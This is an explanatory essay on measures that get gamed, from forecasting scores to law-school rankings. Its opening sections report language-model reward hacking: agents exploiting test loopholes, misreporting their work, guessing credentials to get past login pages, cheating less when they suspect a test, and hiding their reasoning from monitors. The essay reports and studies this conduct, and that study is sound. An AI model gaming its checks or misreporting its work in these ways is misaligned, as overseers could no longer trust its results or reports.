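Outsiders can rarely watch a leading company's model learn such habits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used smaller models and a set of simple grid worlds designed in 2017 for AI safety research. In the worlds meant to test for misdirected rewards, the agent receives a visible score, while the researchers keep a hidden score that measures what they actually want.

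In one world, Boat Race, the goal is to complete laps of a track. The visible score rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so the agent can also collect points by stepping on and off a single arrow. In another, Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden area. The hidden score always penalises taking this route, but the visible score does so only when a supervisor is present.

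The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible score. Before training, all four did badly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest models reached about 22 on Boat Race's visible score by going back and forth over one arrow, but their hidden score ended near zero out of a possible 50 or so. On Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one, so it also improved at the goal, though by less.

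The algorithm compares four attempts at a time and reinforces the better ones. A model that can already read the map goes straight for the nearest points, and those attempts score higher than clumsy efforts to get round the track. Complete laps could earn more, but they never appear among the attempts, so the algorithm cannot reinforce them. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed but did not prevent this outcome on Absent Supervisor. A longer memory of past moves did not help, and neither did a method that assigned credit to individual steps.

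The study also found weaker evidence of reward hacking in four larger models, which it tested without further training. The instructions left out the goal. On Boat Race, GPT-5-mini went back and forth over an arrow but scored only 9 on the visible measure, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 24 by completing laps. GPT-5-mini therefore did poorly on the measure as well as the goal.

To test whether unclear instructions were responsible, Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking model had reached without being told. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, and some of the rest may reflect a difference in ability.

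The hidden score could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on a test of whether it would accept being switched off, because it mistook the tile that could switch it off for an object to collect.

Anthropic has seen training teach its own models unwanted habits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports pre-release tests. In some training tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, it started at a login page without a password, and the training rewarded guessing one. When Anthropic put similar obstacles in tasks that originally lacked this flaw, every Claude model it tested tried to obtain credentials every time.

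Anthropic had used older models to check its tasks for loopholes, but they were not capable enough to find some that newer models could. A later audit flagged about half of the company's computer-use environments because they rewarded shortcuts or left room for them. Anthropic removed these environments from future training until it could improve them.

### Rates for models released in 2026

Recent figures range from zero to about 80%, largely because researchers count different things. The table includes results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from a benchmark of tempting shortcuts that peralice describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The two rows from Rogero's overview cover work by METR and by Cursor, a company that makes coding software.

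| Source | Model | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Coding episodes in training where cheating earned reward | 0.06% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Training episodes with an attempt to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task | About 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Training episodes where the final report contradicted the work | 0.18% |
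| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on a planted, off-task shortcut during very hard security problems | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Serious misconduct flagged in simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks | 0.063% |
| peralice | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating on a benchmark of planted shortcuts | About 10% |
| Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempted reward hacking on early tasks from METR's MirrorCode | About 80% |
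| Rogero | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful SWE-bench Pro solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |

Anthropic's figures depend heavily on how cheating is defined. Mythos 5.1 often looked for answers outside the task, but very rarely gained reward by doing so. Its rewarded cheating rate was 0.06%, down from 0.12% to 0.44% in earlier Claude models. This low rate partly reflects how well Anthropic protected its tests, and would not necessarily carry over to a customer's less protected project.

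The 63% figure comes from an AI auditor that Cursor used to review 731 attempts. SWE-bench Pro consists of programming problems that already have solutions, and an employee who found a published fix would usually be right to use it. But in a benchmark, a retrieved fix is little evidence of whether the model could repair a new fault. METR had a similar difficulty evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Rogero, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

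OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. On security problems with a planted shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Astra misreported its work about a quarter as often as Sol. OpenAI cautions that the security test covered only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

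Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If models behave better when they suspect a test, low rates of serious flags will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore looked separately at the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction overall. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

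Fable 5.2 gives more reason for doubt. In one environment where it often cheated, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53% with the same line. Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions so misleadingly that peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged them as cheating. peralice calls this work, which took a few days, very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema thinks Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

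It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third, *SpecBench*, that found they cheat less.

### Whether the habit spreads

A model that exploits tests produces bad code, and it might also learn more broadly to ignore what people want. Anthropic researchers investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They gave a model information about how to exploit tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to exploit the tests and also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the tasks asked for. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations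 but not from more complex tasks.

The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but this no longer led to other misconduct in the same way. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions also trains the model to disobey, whereas cheating with permission only trains it to follow an odd instruction. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand the effect well and that later work has found gaps in the protection.

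Inoculation does not fix the tests, which still reward code that does not work. Developers could instead penalise shortcuts that a monitor detects, but the monitor's verdict then becomes another measure for the model to satisfy. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way continued to cheat and learned to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them. This removes those opportunities to cheat without teaching the model to hide its cheating, but it helps only with flaws that somebody notices.

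### More code and more useful software

A program may pass every test legitimately and still be something nobody needs. Companies use coding agents to get useful software sooner, and two studies from 2026 measured how much the extra code helped them do that.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled. Colleagues usually review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, before accepting it. The share of changes that the firm later undid did not rise.

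Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

These findings are compatible. For He and colleagues, success means more proposed changes without a higher proportion of failures. A change can count towards that success and still wait months for release, or add a feature few people use. Developers have little reason to revert a harmless feature just because it is unpopular.

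The steady reversion rate is good evidence against the simplest worry, that AI doubled output by filling the firm's programs with obviously broken code. It is weaker evidence about quality in general, because people revert a change only when they notice a fault and consider it serious enough to undo. Since the rate stayed the same while the number of changes doubled, the total number of reversions also roughly doubled. An order to double output also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without producing more software or more reversions.

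If the 180% increase in coding activity and the 30% increase in releases described the same projects, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. The releases might be correspondingly better, or much of the extra code might be stuck in review or never needed.

Downloads are a better measure of useful software than lines of code, but still an imperfect one. A security fix can help existing users without attracting new ones, and a firm's internal software may have no public downloads. People also have limited time to try new programs, however easy they are to write. Flat downloads therefore do not show that the additional code was worthless, but they are a good reason not to treat a 180% rise in coding activity as a 180% rise in useful software.

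## Forecasters scored on their probabilities

A coding agent that can read its tests may be able to pass them without doing the task. Weather forecasts can be scored with a measure that avoids this problem, because a forecaster who knows exactly how it works still does best by reporting the probabilities she believes.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One problem was that forecasters could resort to "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than what the weather will do. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this, and he found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

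Forecasts can be checked against the weather, which does not depend on what anyone predicted. But one dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, so the measure has to compare a probability with an outcome that is either yes or no.

### Why honesty gives the best score

For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is now usually written as (q − x)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p. Her expected score is

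p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Both sides expand to p − 2pq + q². The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on her report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. Any report other than her real belief therefore makes her expected score worse. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

Many scores that look reasonable lack this property. The table shows the score that a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect under squared error and under absolute error (the distance between forecast and outcome).

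| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely should claim to be certain of it if she is scored on absolute error. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that absolute error rewards people for reporting the median, which in this case is "yes".

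The Brier score also rewards knowledge. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier's original version counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles both figures.)

Infinitely many scores are strictly proper, and they can rank forecasters differently. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 51% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90%, but the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, reverses that order. Strict propriety also makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the forecaster cares solely about her expected score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows how impatience can change her best report. Suppose she is predicting whether something will happen within five years. If it happens, she may get paid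 early, and if it doesn't, she must wait for the deadline. If she values the later payment 10% less and believes the chance is 50%, her best report is about 53%.

### Calibrated and useless

People often judge forecasters by *calibration* instead. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, on about 20% of the days when she says 20%, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration is reasonable to want because it lets other people take her forecasts at face value.

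But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell rainy days from dry ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster predicts each day perfectly and another always says 50%, the long-run average. Both are calibrated. The Brier score separates them because it is the sum of calibration error and *refinement*. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. Refinement is how much the weather varied among days that received the same forecast. The third forecaster in the table recognises the pattern but is too cautious.

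| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Of the three forecasters, only the cautious one is badly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic than those of the forecaster who always says 50%.

Rewarding calibration alone can penalise honesty. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities will hardly ever use the same number twice. If she gives a 41.3% chance of rain on only one day, the observed frequency of rain for that forecast is either 0% or 100%, so the usual measure gives her an error of at least one third. Saying 50% every time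 brings the error close to zero. Hartline and colleagues found that every earlier measure of calibration also favoured the constant forecast, and they constructed one under which honest forecasts have the lowest expected error.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who always gives the long-run average has to know what that average will be. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that even without this knowledge, a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration on any sequence of weather if she can choose her forecasts partly at random.

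The forecaster must randomise. Suppose it rains whenever she forecasts a chance of rain below 50% and stays dry whenever she forecasts 50% or more. She will then be wrong every day if she follows a fixed rule. If she randomises, the weather can still depend on her past forecasts and her method, but not on today's draw.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that journals at first rejected the result because it "cannot be true", and gives a short proof. It treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather and wants to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day she works out the probability of rain and announces it to the nearest 10%. On days when she says 70%, the real chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck will move the frequency of rain by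 no more than another five points or so, and her error stays within ten.

The forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy, but by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 she does not need to. The theorem covers finite games in which players may randomise. If a player can achieve a certain result against each of her opponent's strategies when she knows which one she faces, she also has a single strategy that does at least as well against all of them. This game is finite because the number of days is fixed and the forecaster uses only a limited set of forecasts. She therefore has one randomised forecasting method that keeps her calibrated against every rainmaker. About a thousand days are enough to reduce the expected error to ten percentage points, and about a million to reduce it to one. Hart's argument shows only that the method exists, but other researchers have since found simple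 ways to carry it out.

The theorem means that a good calibration record is no evidence of expertise if the forecaster might have been aiming for good calibration. The method controls only the calibration part of the Brier score, so the forecasts of someone who uses it without knowing anything about the weather may distinguish between days no better than a constant forecast of 50% would.

Calibration still has value. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for identifying experts, but they also show how to gain calibration without losing expertise. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. If it has rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, her next 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather.

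### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

A Brier score alone doesn't always show whether a forecaster is an expert. If each day's weather is a fair coin toss, the best possible forecaster scores 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. The score can compare two people on the same events, but no single passing mark suits every climate. Theorists therefore looked for a pass-or-fail test that true experts would almost always pass and pretenders could not be sure of passing.

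An ignorant forecaster can pass a large class of tests by randomising. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) summarises the central result, which applies to any test that reaches its verdict in finite time and is unlikely to fail a true expert whatever process generates the data. In one of the paper's examples, the tester has a benchmark that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of rainy and dry days, and the forecaster passes if she gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. She picks one sequence at random, gives it zero probability, and shares its benchmark probability among all the others. She then beats the benchmark unless that one sequence occurs. With ten days there are 1,024 sequences, so she passes at least 99.9% of the time.

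Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, avoid this problem by requiring the forecaster to announce a complete theory in advance, with a probability of rain after every possible history. The test examines the whole theory instead of only its forecasts for the histories that occurred. A true expert passes with certainty. Any method of picking theories at random fails on a set of outcome sequences that is large in a topological sense, but such a set can still be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that, for any finite list of processes that might be generating the data, a pretender can make rejection unlikely under all of them. The verdict may also depend on an infinite sequence of outcomes.

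Pomatto's solution, which is closer to ordinary science, is for the tester to assume that the true process belongs to some family and accept only theories from that family. Suppose everyone agrees that each day has the same independent chance of rain, but only an expert knows what it is. The trick of excluding one sequence is no longer available, since no theory in the family does that. A pretender has to name a probability, and the tester will find out after enough days if it is wrong. Pomatto proves that a family is testable exactly when an observer who spreads her belief over it can arrive at forecasts that differ sharply from those of every member. The best test then compares the forecaster with such an observer, and passes the forecaster if she gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the observer did. The tester must have chosen the right family, because if the weather follows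 a process outside it, the rules exclude the honest expert's theory.

### One prize for the best score

Organisers usually rank forecasters and reward those at the top, rather than paying them all according to their scores. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters", and Netflix offered $1 million for the best predictions of its users' film ratings. A forecaster in such a contest wants to beat the others, and the proof that honest forecasts earn the best expected score doesn't show that they give the best chance of winning.

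Witkowski and colleagues give a simple case. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not occur, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does occur, which she considers 80% likely. This improves her chance of winning the prize even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

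In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Some of the effort he could have put into predicting basketball went into predicting other entrants.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem need not fade as the number of events grows, contrary to a common assumption, and that even the best forecaster may misreport. Suppose she can predict each event with 90% confidence, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. Their average score is always 0.25. If she reports 90%, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her prediction. Reporting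 70% raises that limit to 40%. Over 11 events, she protects her advantage by understating her confidence, which cuts her chance of losing from 1.9% to 0.3%.

The incentive never quite disappears, but in this example it becomes tiny with hundreds of events, because she is almost certain to win either way. Even a slight concern for her actual score should then keep her honest. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other. The distortion should therefore be worst in short contests and in those where weak entrants need luck to win.

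Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their repair is a lottery in which better forecasts buy a better chance. Let R be 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With n forecasters and one event, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her R − the average R of the others).

Her chance of winning now rises in a straight line with her own score, and she can't influence the rest of the formula, so she again does best by reporting her real belief. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win with probability 50.5% if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

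The drawback, as those figures also show, is that chance largely decides the winner. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As independent events accumulate, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Forecasters still do best in this version by reporting their true probabilities if they think that one event tells them nothing about the others, an assumption that would fail for, say, a set of elections on the same day.

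Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery. Organisers dislike the randomness, and the lotteries need many more events to find the best forecaster than the ordinary method would if everyone were honest. Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, weighted by how accurate those forecasters proved to be. Someone who gave 6% to an event that had a 5% chance would then receive only a small penalty if it happened. On real forecasting data, scores from this method predicted forecasters' performance on new questions better than standard scores did. But the researchers have not proved that honest forecasting is the best strategy under this method, and it could penalise a forecaster who knows something that nobody else does.

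### Forecasts that change the event

Everything so far assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. That is true of rain, but forecasting a bank run can lead depositors to withdraw their money. Suppose that the chance of a run is 30% plus half of whatever probability a famous forecaster publishes. If she says 60%, the chance is 60%, so her forecast is accurate and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she says 100%, the chance rises to 80%. Her forecast is wrong by 20 points, but her expected score improves to 0.20 because the outcome is easier to predict. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate even under a strictly proper score, and doing so makes a bank run more likely.

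In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied how far a better score could fix this. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, they can design scores that make the best-scoring report as close to accurate as they like. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%.

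As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can allow for the reaction and still come true, like the 60% in the bank example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learning algorithm can find such calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people respond, but that these forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose banks follow a published forecast so closely when lending to small firms that each firm's chance of survival becomes whatever was forecast. A forecast of 50% for every firm would be calibrated but give no information about which firms will survive. A forecast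 of 0% would make a firm fail and a forecast of 100% would make it survive, yet both would earn a perfect Brier score.

Doctors often make forecasts in order to change the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months when both groups were treated. The hospital stops treating the second group, and their survival falls to 20%. The model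 now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because it has led doctors to withhold radiotherapy from patients who benefited from it.

A calibration check would have revealed this, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But a good model would fail the same check. If doctors give preventive drugs to people with a predicted 20% risk of a heart attack and only 10% go on to have one, the prediction looks wrong because the drugs worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The proof covers a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one.

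A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one. Guidance on medical AI from American and European regulators focuses on monitoring predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would rather give the model to a random selection of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

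## Law school rankings and goals that change to fit the score

A hospital manager who admits a patient just to meet the four-hour target can still want the patient to recover. But people who work towards a score sometimes come to want the score itself. Sociologists have studied this in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990.

### How schools and applicants responded

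Some American law schools used to train legal scholars, while others prepared students for corporate firms or served poor communities nearby. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, takes this account from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. A school that kept to an unusual mission usually fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools therefore reorganised their admissions and teaching around the ranking formula, which at the time depended most on new students' undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores, and on how many graduates found jobs.

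Espeland and Sauder describe schools moving scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some schools admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores the magazine did not count at the time. Others gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the reported employment rate. The temporary jobs mainly improved the figures, but moving the scholarship money changed who could afford to become a lawyer.

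ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that the two sociologists called this spending a kind of "arms race" in an earlier article, for which they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. Schools can't all win, because the average rank of the 194 schools on the list stays at about 97 however much they spend.

Many deans may have disliked all this and done it anyway. Nguyen thinks the schools' behaviour could be a response to bad incentives, and he finds clearer evidence of changed goals among applicants. Sauder and Lancaster found in *Do Rankings Matter?* that the rankings affected the decisions of both students and schools during admissions. But an applicant who chooses by rank may just want a good job, since employers look at rank too. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and concluded that most applicants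 cared about rank directly. They assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the list determined which school that was.

People who discuss law schools online probably care more about rank than other applicants do, so "most" may be too strong. Earlier applicants may also have done less soul-searching than the book suggests, since students surely cared about prestige before 1990. Still, a single numbered list plausibly made it easier for applicants to skip asking what they wanted from a legal education.

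### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Heather Gerken, then dean of Yale Law School, announced that Yale would stop giving *U.S. News* data for the ranking. Harvard and more than 60 other schools joined the boycott. They objected that the formula made it harder to admit a diverse class and keep legal education affordable. According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Law School Ranking*, 12 of the 14 leading schools boycotted the 2023–24 edition. *U.S. News* ranked them anyway by relying more on public data.

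The new formula cut the weight of reputation from 40% to 25%, according to BCG Attorney Search's *2026 US News Law School Rankings*. It gave more weight to employment and to results in the bar exam, which graduates must pass to practise law. Undergraduate grades now counted for 4% and a school's acceptance rate for 1%, according to Blueprint Prep's *2026 U.S. News Law School Rankings Recap*. This probably made the list more useful to applicants, most of whom want to qualify and find work. It also made ranks less stable, because the top schools have very similar results, according to The American Bazaar. In a class of 200, two graduates without jobs lower the employment rate by a full percentage point.

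In April 2026 Yale lost first place for the first time in 36 years. One reason may be that U.S. News gives extra credit for passing the bar exam in states where more people fail. LawFuel's *Yale Dethroned* notes that Stanford's graduates sit California's notoriously hard exam, while Yale's sit New York's. The table shows how eight schools that joined the boycott have fared since. Its data come from TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) and *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026). The last column ranks the schools by reputation among legal academics.

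| School | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Academic reputation, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yale | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvard | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Virginia | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| NYU | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Columbia | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Berkeley | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Georgetown | 15 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 11 |

Legal academics still place Berkeley fifth, so they evidently have not adopted the magazine's order, though past rankings may have influenced their opinions. Applicants also seem to consider more than rank. The law professor Derek Muller says in Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* that more and more of them focus on cost or employment. But Yale's fall was major news in the profession, and Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) welcomed readers back to caring about "a list we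 all pretend not to believe in".

### Value capture

Nguyen calls what happened to the applicants *value capture*. It begins when someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still being worked out, enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of them, often a number. Her values are captured if she adopts that version unaltered and it comes to dominate her decisions. In an interview about his book *The Score* (2026), quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen said more briefly that "the simplified version takes over."

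Using a measure is not in itself value capture. A student who wants to work for immigration reform may look for a highly ranked school because a prestigious degree will give her influence. If she would still choose a lower-ranked school for better training in activism, the ranking has not captured her values.

Capture can also be voluntary. People buy step counters because they expect the daily score to make them walk more, and often it does. Nguyen therefore doesn't rest his argument on a loss of autonomy, though he thinks there may be a good argument of that kind. His argument is about what happens to people who adopt ready-made values:

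1. People learn which particular values suit them by living with those values for a while and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram.
2. Values that someone has adjusted in this way tend to fit her personality and circumstances, and so help her life go well.
3. A large institution needs measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so individuals cannot adjust them.
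4. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own value therefore gives up the adjustment, and her value will probably fit her less well.

Nguyen illustrates the first two steps with his own rock climbing. Like many climbers, he began by trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them delicately, and came home feeling restored.

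For the third step he borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. English land was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was small in a fertile valley and much larger on poor soil, so only local people could say how big it was. A distant official could not administer such a unit but could easily use acres, which are the same size everywhere but don't show how many people the land will feed. People can adopt uniform measures like this without bad intentions, since a charity with branches in 40 countries needs them just as a tax office does.

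Nguyen doubts that a better measure would help, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose one law school scores 9 out of 10 for corporate law and 3 for public-interest work, and another scores 4 and 8. A ranking that gives corporate law 70% of the weight puts the first school ahead, by 7.2 to 5.2. An applicant who would reverse the weights should prefer the second, by 6.8 to 4.8. Even if all the scores are accurate, no single set of weights will suit both her and an applicant who wants to join a corporate firm. A website that let applicants set their own weights would be a real improvement, but they would first have to decide what the weights should be. A ready-made ranking is tempting because it spares them that work.

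Shared scores still have considerable benefits. An applicant with no lawyers in her family may have no one to ask about a school's character and no money to visit it, and a public list gives her some of what better-connected applicants already know. Common figures also make it harder for a school to use its mission as an excuse if its graduates keep failing the bar exam. Nguyen accepts that a shared target can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. He gives vaccination rates and carbon emissions as examples, because people can achieve much more on these by working together towards one figure. He sees far less to gain from everybody having the same idea of fitness or the same taste in music. He proposes a kind of federalism, in which people pursue some values through large institutions, some in small communities and some alone.

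The law schools are somewhere in between. Applicants need common facts about jobs, exam results and fees, but they can have these without a single ranking from 1 to 194.

### Why scores in games do less harm

Nguyen, who has written a book on the philosophy of games, likes games even though their scores are at least as crude as any ranking. Ordinary goals are hard to define and often conflict, and it can be hard to tell whether one has achieved them. In a game, the player knows exactly what to do and how well she is doing. Nguyen describes this clarity as a brief refuge from the complications of ordinary values. A citation count or a school's rank offers the same relief, which helps explain why people adopt institutional measures so readily.

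In *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring is so enjoyable in games and so deadening elsewhere. Part of the answer comes from his earlier work on games, which distinguishes playing in order to win from trying to win because the struggle is enjoyable. A mother playing chess with her daughter tries hard for an hour to trap the king. When the game ends, she no longer cares about trapping it, and she can judge the evening by whether they both had a good time. She could also have chosen another game. An applicant can't set aside a law school's rank in the same way, because employers and colleagues may judge her by it for years.

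Games protect only players who can stop and change the goal. The climbing scale that made Nguyen miserable was a score in a game. He escaped because he was free to choose another aim for his climbing. Changing aims is harder for someone whose income or reputation depends on the score.

### Managers who treat the measure as the goal

An observer cannot easily tell whether someone pursues a measure for a reward or has come to confuse it with the goal. Accounting researchers have tried to separate the two by experiment. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, introduced the term *surrogation* for managers' tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may begin to treat survey scores as satisfaction itself.

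In two experiments, researchers compared people in the role of managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy with others whose pay depended on several. Surrogation was more common with a single measure. It persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when favouring the measure meant giving up money, so self-interest does not fully explain it.

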